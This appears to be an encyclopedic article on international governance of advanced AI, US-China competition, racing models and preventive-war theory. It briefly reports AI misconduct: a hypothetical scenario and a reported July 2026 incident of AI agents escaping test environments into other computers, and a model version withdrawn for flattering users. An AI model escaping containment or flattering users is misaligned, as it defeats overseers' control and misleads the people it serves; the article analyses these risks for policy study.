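# International institutions for advanced AI and the risk of instability between states

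## What advanced AI, international institutions and stability mean

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules, bodies and understandings through which states try to manage the technology together. Interest in it has grown as AI systems have become more capable and as rivalry has grown between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest systems. The main worries are that powerful AI could do great harm directly, through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and that the competition to build it could push states toward war. Measures against one danger can aggravate the other. For example, a limit on AI development may make the technology safer but still raise tension if each side suspects the other of secretly ignoring it.

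### Advanced AI, AGI and superintelligence

Advanced AI, often called "frontier AI", means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. A general-purpose system can write software, translate a contract and plan an experiment, whereas a narrow one does a single job such as recognising faces. A model that counts as advanced this year may not count next year, which makes the term harder to write into an agreement.

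Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to perform most such tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition, but most of the definitions in it require valuable work at or above human level, across a general range of tasks and with some autonomy. Measuring AI against a leading expert rather than an average worker can shift the date AGI arrives by years. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and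 a few authors maintain that it already exists. These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about what the term means.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and it remains a theoretical possibility. In the usual account of how it could come about, AI helps with AI research, and each better system speeds up work on its successor. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the coding agents AI companies now use in their own engineering may be an early stage of it. Sceptics answer that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The speed matters for relations between states because a fast explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position.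 Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers keep to the narrow sense.

### Who leads, and by how much

In late 2026, the strongest models come from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. AI abilities are uneven. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), shows the top models exceeding human baselines in science and coding, while robots succeed in 12 percent of real-world tasks. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

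Most analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range from four to 14. Its data for that comparison end in December 2025. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes seven months when he considers what the two countries might be willing to sign. Newer estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months for released models and adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models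 may fall behind*, also reported six to seven months at the end of November and warned that the gap could grow to nine. The best current estimate is therefore six to seven months for released models. A gap of eight or nine months is plausible for the models companies have in-house, but that figure rests on one author's judgement.

The gap means that American models reached today's Chinese level about seven months ago. It doesn't measure how long China will need to reach today's American level, which depends on talent, how much AI itself speeds up AI development, and other factors that scaling01 lists in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

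A small difference in scores can take half a year to close, so headlines that report near-parity contradict the others less than they seem to. Stanford's index put the gap at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". On the Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 at the end of 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier of that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap corresponds to seven to eight months of progress.

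Averages also hide differences between fields. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a British-American test of cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute, in a study of cyber tasks covered by NDTV, put other leading Chinese models only four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When ability grows this fast, a model can score far below its rivals and still be only months behind them.

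This matters outside the industry because governments reason from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If that is typical, measuring the gap better will not by itself persuade the leading state to accept limits.

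### Compute and the makers of chips

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, and the number of calculations they perform. Governance proposals often focus on compute because outsiders can count it, at least in principle. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI capability is harder to count than planes and missiles. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and supply with power.

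Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type. Nearly all of the fast memory these chips need comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A handful of governments acting together could therefore decide who gets the means to train an advanced model, or at least demand a record of where the chips go. But they could not tell from a chip how its owner will use it, because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and the same hardware can serve a hospital or an air force.

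The US already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the effect is large. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk reports. (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries' total compute.) Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP would expect this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is seven months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If IFP is right, ending Chinese access to American models would widen the lead. However, there is little evidence for how much of the difference distillation explains.

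China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but this does not make up for its shortage of compute. Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as the binding limit. In testimony to Congress, Chan gave scarce capital as a second reason Chinese startups lack compute.

The narrow supply chain is also a risk to peace, however, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Limiting compute also wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable. Finke expects it to keep improving under a cap on the computing power used to train a model, thanks to better data and algorithms.

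### Agreements without an enforcer

An international institution is a lasting arrangement between states that sets rules, shares information or carries out common tasks. It may or may not include an organisation, and its legal form can vary.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Most treaties contain terms for leaving. If a treaty has no such terms, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to withdraw only if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. There are rare exceptions, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. An international organisation has its own staff, budget and tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors to nuclear sites. A treaty does not require an organisation, and the Biological Weapons Convention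 has no inspectorate.

In an informal arrangement, states coordinate without taking on a legal duty, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do when they follow common export guidelines. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. A unilateral measure is one that a state takes alone. It is not an international institution, but it can change what other states do. The ChinaTalk essay argues that an American slowdown would leave Chinese laboratories with fewer new models to learn from, so the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

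An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to whether states will comply. Courts and police can enforce a contract within a country, but no authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, each of which can veto action by the UN Security Council. Such an agreement must therefore largely enforce itself, which means that each party must always expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Roughly, a state will be tempted to cheat when the gain from cheating exceeds the loss if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Finke assumes that material penalties for great powers would be minor and that a violation would mainly damage their reputation, which is worth more if states with advanced AI and states without it continue to gain from trading with each other. He also mentions a more favourable design in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI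 infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them, but he does not rely on it.

Advanced AI strains both sides of this calculation. If cheating gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, that state need not fear punishment later, because no one will be able to punish it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Good intentions at the signing do not help, since the other party has to worry about the government that will be in office in five years.

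Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, can help by raising the chance that violators are caught. But detection has to come early enough for others to respond. A breakout is a party's rapid move, secret or open, past the limits of an agreement, and the response window is the time between detecting a breakout and the moment when others can no longer counter it. If inspectors find a hidden data centre a week before its owner gains an unassailable lead, the window is too short for the discovery to make a difference.

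### The two parts of strategic stability

Strategic stability, an idea from nuclear strategy, means that rival powers see no gain in striking first and little need to build up arms against each other. Either of these conditions can hold without the other.

Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first when tension is high. Suppose two states each keep 100 missiles in silos, every missile carries three warheads, and one warhead reliably destroys one silo. Whoever fires first needs 34 missiles to destroy the other's entire force and has 66 left. Both sides know this, so even a government that wants peace has reason to fire before the other does. If each missile carried only one warhead, the attacker would have to fire all 100 and would have none left either, so the incentive to strike first would disappear even though the number of missiles was the same. Crisis stability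 therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

Arms-race stability means that neither state feels pressure to build up its arsenal. A first strike is pointless when the missiles it would target are on submarines that nobody can find. But if one state then builds a missile defence, the other will want more missiles to get through it, and both arsenals will grow even though neither state plans to attack.

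AI can affect both parts. It can set off a technology race, in which coming first brings a large reward but moving faster reduces safety. Each side invests more because the other does. AI can also create a motive for a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike thought to be imminent.) One proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would turn this motive into a form of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI.

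Stability depends on what leaders believe about their rivals' capabilities as much as on the capabilities themselves. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies in effect that this may not be enough to keep the peace, because a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is close to such a capability could still order an attack to stop the rival from gaining it.

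### War, economic disruption and loss of control

"Stability" has other meanings in everyday use, but Kreps and colleagues generally reserve it for the absence of conflict between states. They acknowledge that AGI might upset economies and institutions without leading to war. Economic disruption means lost jobs, failing firms and sudden shifts of wealth. Loss of control means AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the new danger, since arms races have always carried the risk of war and of being overtaken. These problems also need different remedies. A hotline between two capitals may prevent a war, but it doesn't retrain workers who lose their jobs or keep AI under control.

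These dangers can nevertheless make each other worse. In a hypothetical case, companies in country A automate most office work within two years. Unemployment rises, and the government, which now depends on those companies for growth, lets them release the next model with less testing. The model gets out of its test environment and into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but these computers run country B's power grid. The two countries are already in a dispute over a strait. B's generals see an intrusion from A's territory and cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. A's government denies ordering it, but B's generals cannot rely on that, because A would also deny an attack it had ordered.

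## Technology races and the pressure to neglect safety

In the hypothetical case above, country A let its companies test less because it depended on them for growth. Fear of a foreign rival can have the same effect. Formal models describe when that fear leads competitors to cut precautions, but the evidence is mixed on whether the United States and China are in such a race.

### What counts as a race

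A technology race rewards whoever comes first, so it needs something like a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify this as a decisive strategic advantage. They remark that there is no race for gross domestic product because no level of it ends the contest. By their definition, a state races to AGI only if its main motive in AI policy is to get there before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors.

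An arms race can go on indefinitely. If one state builds 100 missiles, the other can build 100 more the next year, so a temporary lag need not be fatal. In ordinary economic competition, a company that comes second can still sell its product, and buyers usually gain from the rivalry. Economists also study patent races, which only one firm wins. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that in many of those models, society loses the money that losing firms spend on research. In a race for a risky technology, the loss is a disaster that harms winner and loser alike.

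### How a rival lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later work often uses as a starting point. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.6, the winner's AI has a 60 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

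Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose Team A has capability 0.9, Team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of about 0.5. If B let A win, it would expect only 0.4, which is A's 80 percent chance of success times the 0.5 that A's success is worth to B. So B would cut its precautions and win. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.6. B would then need a safety level of 0.3 to match A's score, and its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it competed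 at that level or let A win. B no longer gains by competing, so A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1. In the example this is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster climbs to 70 percent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but B's capability is 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. B loses in every case, but the threat of competition from B is enough to make A careless.

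The formulas in the model also give the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might assign. When capability can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the risks of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
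| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams in a race raises the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. More enmity raises it because teams mind losing more. Information about capability can also raise it. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so the cut often isn't worth the danger. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut precautions.

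There are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own. With two teams, enmity 0.1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, full information lowers the risk from 70 percent to 19 percent.

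These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on the model's scale from 0 to 1, and the teams in the model cannot wait, negotiate or inspect each other. The mechanism still applies in the real world, where a competitor can make the leader less safe without ever deploying anything.

### Waiting, learning and catching up

In a preliminary paper, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race in which two states can wait before deploying. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off and learn more. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

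Safety research can therefore backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle into holding off, and they deploy only the weaker version even if the laggard catches up. If engineers bring that chance to just below 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the total risk goes up. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further improvements lower the total risk again, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version and can't become more reckless. For the same reason, safety research starts to reduce the total risk sooner when enmity is high. This result supports combining safety research with limits on deployment, especially when the research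 yields only small improvements.

In this model, whether a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous depends on the laggard, whereas in the example with Teams A and B it always did. A laggard that is far behind, or that could accept its rival's victory, tends not to cut corners, so the risk rises if it catches up. A hostile laggard that is not far behind knows that it can win only by cutting corners, and it becomes more careful once it has drawn level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the United Kingdom would probably not rush a dangerous weapon to get ahead of the United States, but that Russia might.

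It is therefore unclear whether the world would be safer if China closed its gap of about seven months with the United States. A capable China that was still behind could be more dangerous than one that had caught up if Chinese leaders regarded an American victory as a catastrophe, but the present gap might be safer if they regarded it as merely unwelcome. Enmity is the only factor in this model that never lowers the risk when it increases, so the case for reducing it does not depend on getting the rest of the analysis right.

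### When both sides choose to accelerate

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models what would lead a government to speed up AGI development. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller reward, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the danger is greater. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before c is subtracted, so it is worthwhile only if this gain is larger than c.

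Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 20. If c is 10, each country gets 60 when both keep to the baseline and 50 when both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 70 and leaves its rival with 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60.

If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it gets when both stay slow, so neither has reason to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it gets 30 by keeping up and 10 by staying slow. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Fear of the technology is not enough to end the race here, because each government must also believe that the other shares the fear and will act on it.

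That conclusion depends on an assumption in the model, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that one reckless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. If a second racer instead raised the loss from 30 to 55, keeping up would be worth 5 and staying slow would be worth 10. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to let its rival race alone.

They also consider a version in which the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose again that c is 10, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10, and that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is worthwhile only if the slower pace earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments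 think AGI is near. While AGI is still unlikely, threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can help, provided each side can detect cheating and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than a mutual race.

Information can thus help countries cooperate, even though it made the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* more reckless. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), whom Abraham and colleagues cite, examined how changes in what competitors know can promote cooperation. The effect probably depends on the kind of information. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, but one who sees evidence that the rival is keeping to a slower pace has less reason to do so.

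### Whether the United States and China are racing

American politicians talk as if there were a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US try to get to AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

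Some policies are consistent with talk of a race. The United States restricts chip exports to China and subsidises chip factories at home, and the Chinese state invests heavily in its own chip industry. But a state would also do these things if it wanted a stronger economy or a better army, and neither aim has an end point that states could race to reach.

There is better evidence that companies are cutting corners. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but that by 2025 external testing took a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.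 These companies compete mainly with each other, so his examples show a commercial race within the West more clearly than a race between two states.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it wants to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues add that China may care more about spreading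 AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

This case is plausible but far from proven. Rendall and colleagues rely largely on other analysts' readings of China's public behaviour to judge its intentions, and a government racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. They themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's shortage of compute also makes its conduct hard to interpret, because a country without enough chips will look restrained whether or not it wants to be. The evidence indicates that there is a commercial race, that the US government talks about racing and sometimes acts accordingly, and that China is competing intensely in AI, but it does not establish that reaching AGI first is the main aim of Chinese policy.

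Believing that there is a race could nevertheless start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. This is the logic of the coordination game, in which each country accelerates if it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and stress that a state's own conduct affects its opponent's.

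### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three risks, the simplest being that the United States could lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AGI reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it to work on safety. This is the best argument for racing on safety grounds, because a country with no lead has no time to spare. However, it works only if the United States can get far enough ahead without provoking a Chinese attack and then uses the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use it that way. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home.

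War is another risk, because a race can provoke a preventive attack.

A race also makes loss of control more likely. It takes time, money and staff away from alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI pursues the goals its makers intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. If several groups can build superintelligence but disagree about whether it is safe, the least cautious group decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, so the number probably overstates how many groups matter.

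Governments might accept this danger knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such officials have an enmity at or near 1. Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, which is outside the model's range.

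Slowing down also has drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they present the case for speed before responding to it. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and raise incomes, and a delay would postpone these benefits. Alignment research may also depend on access to more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing down would improve safety less than it seems to, although it would still give governments more time to prepare.

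### Speed or ambiguity

Sarah Kreps, a scholar of international relations, argues in her chapter of the RAND volume that a fast move to AGI could make war less likely. She sees the main danger in the long period beforehand, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. They assume the worst, build up their capabilities, and may even strike before the other side gets stronger. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

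Kreps argues that AGI could then reduce the uncertainty itself. A government might use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect other countries, and so avoid a step that the rival would misread. Governments and companies could build separate systems for this purpose but agree on how to test them and present the results. She concedes that the systems could be wrong and that leaders might trust them too much.

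Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger. Competition rewards companies and governments for cutting corners, and the damage grows as AI becomes more powerful and armies begin to rely on it. His scenarios include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, AI escaping human control, and a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The Cold War rivals took years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable balance, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

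Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and shortening it further would achieve little.

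Kreps's historical example also fits her argument poorly. The crises she cites came after the atomic bomb arrived, while both sides were still adjusting to it. This suggests that the uncertainty can continue after a powerful technology arrives, and that its most dangerous phase may begin then.

Kreps's argument depends even more on transparency. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and she admits that a state that opens up may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not. A race makes that problem worse by rewarding secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that even if both sides opened up, hostile competitors who can see how close they are will take more risks. Kreps's proposal would therefore work best if states showed each other their precautions as well as their progress, but a racing state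 has the most reason to hide how few precautions it takes.

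## Preventive attack and the problem of credible promises

Openness between rivals would not remove every reason for war. Even if two governments agree about how strong each is, understand each other's aims and want to avoid fighting, one may still attack because it expects to become the weaker of the two. This is a commitment problem, and it is the main theoretical reason to fear that AI could lead one great power to attack another.

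### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of what is in dispute would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two convincing reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one.

One reason states go to war is that governments hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could have corrected them only by revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made winning harder. A state with a secret advance in AI would face the same problem.

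The other answer is the commitment problem, which arises here because power is shifting. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the rising state's promise not to exploit its strength will be worthless once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. In his reading, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could dictate terms. The United States did not expect Iraq to invade America. The rising state's character matters less than one might think, because even a moderate government will tend to use bargaining power when it has it.

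*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting now. It can hand over part of this today but can only promise the rest. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. The same shift may therefore pass without war if it is spread over many periods. Powell finds this mechanism in pre-emptive attacks too, because a state that holds its fire shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first.

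### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state can divide or fight over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

War now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most today's whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rising state can offer 0.1 and expect it to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

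War leaves the rising state with 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the two states together get 1.8 from a total of 2. Both would prefer a split that gave the rising state 0.6 and the other state 1.4. But even if the rising state gave up all of today's prize, it would still have to give 0.4 in the second period, when the other state could not force it to give more than 0.1.

Changing one number at a time shows what could prevent the attack:

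| Change | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Does the declining state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Its later chance of winning is 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No, if it gets enough today |
| War costs each side 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No, if it gets enough today |
| It is sure of at least 0.3 later | 1.3 | 1.3 or more | It no longer gains by attacking |

If the declining state would still have a 0.5 chance of winning a later war, it keeps enough bargaining power to make waiting worthwhile. Greater damage from war can also make peace the better choice, but only if the damage exceeds 0.4. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of war and the value of peace by 0.1 each, because a state that fears war more will also have to accept less later.

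Powell's version of the model, in which war permanently destroys a fixed share of the prize, gives a similar result. If governments care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when its loss in the probability of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives, exceeds the share destroyed. A loss of about 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but no loss is large enough if war destroys half.

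The guarantee of 0.3 is the case that matters for institutions. The rising state would gladly give it, since it would then get up to 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it can expect if its rival attacks. But in the second period, it can gain 0.2 by breaking the guarantee. An institution would have to provide something that still holds then, such as a penalty larger than 0.2 or an asset that the rising state handed over earlier and can't take back. Fearon finds a precedent for handing over assets in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains so that no one had reason to attack them.

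The example assumes that the rising state sets the terms in the second period, as in Fearon's model. If the declining state set them instead, it could demand up to 0.3, because war in that period would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the rising state. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to the declining state, the same as attacking in the first period. If its later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, however, the declining state would attack no matter which state set the terms.

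### Would AI meet the conditions?

The argument that AI could cause a preventive war has four premises, all open to objection: AI will give the leading state a large advantage, its rival will foresee this, an attack could prevent it, and nothing the leading state promises will reassure the rival.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists the advantages that enthusiasts expect from AGI, including military and cyber power that no other state can resist, defences that hold even against a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that any of this would give a state much leverage over a nuclear power, which can respond to a threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. In the example, a nuclear arsenal sets a minimum for the declining state's later share, much as a guarantee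 would. Fearon's objection is persuasive as long as AI cannot defeat nuclear retaliation. It is weaker for disputes over markets or influence over smaller countries, where a nuclear threat would be hard to believe, but a government would also be less willing to start a major war over those.

The rival must also foresee the shift while it can still act. Mueller expects outsiders to find progress toward AGI hard to predict or monitor, and he assumes that economies and armies will need more than a few years to absorb the technology. A shift that slow would leave time to adjust. An intelligence explosion would not, but it might also arrive with too little warning for a government to attack first. The danger is greatest if a government sees the shift coming but has time to respond only with force. Even a rival that foresees the shift may not mind it. Mueller suggests that China might be content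 to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can of their research and then put the technology to better use.

An attack has to do more than destroy buildings. In the example, the winner keeps the prize for good, but a strike on a data centre might delay a rival by a year and leave its researchers' knowledge and its copied models intact. The declining state would then face the same choice again, against an angrier opponent that had learned to hide. Some attacks take few resources, however, and Mueller warns that even a small chance of success may tempt a government if hackers or agents can carry them out. He adds that attacks small enough to conceal probably achieve less, which limits their appeal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) nevertheless expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance.

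These premises are in some tension with the claim that no assurance can work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, an enemy can find and bomb them, but inspectors can also find and count them. If it depends on ideas and modest hardware, it is much harder to check whether a state is keeping an agreement or whether an attack has succeeded. The case for preventive war is strongest when a project is vulnerable to bombing and its owner cannot or will not accept limits on it.

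### Attacking to keep a monopoly

The fullest study of the question for AI comes from two researchers at RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, take rapid progress toward AGI as given and examine the political consequences. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
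- how well the various preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable

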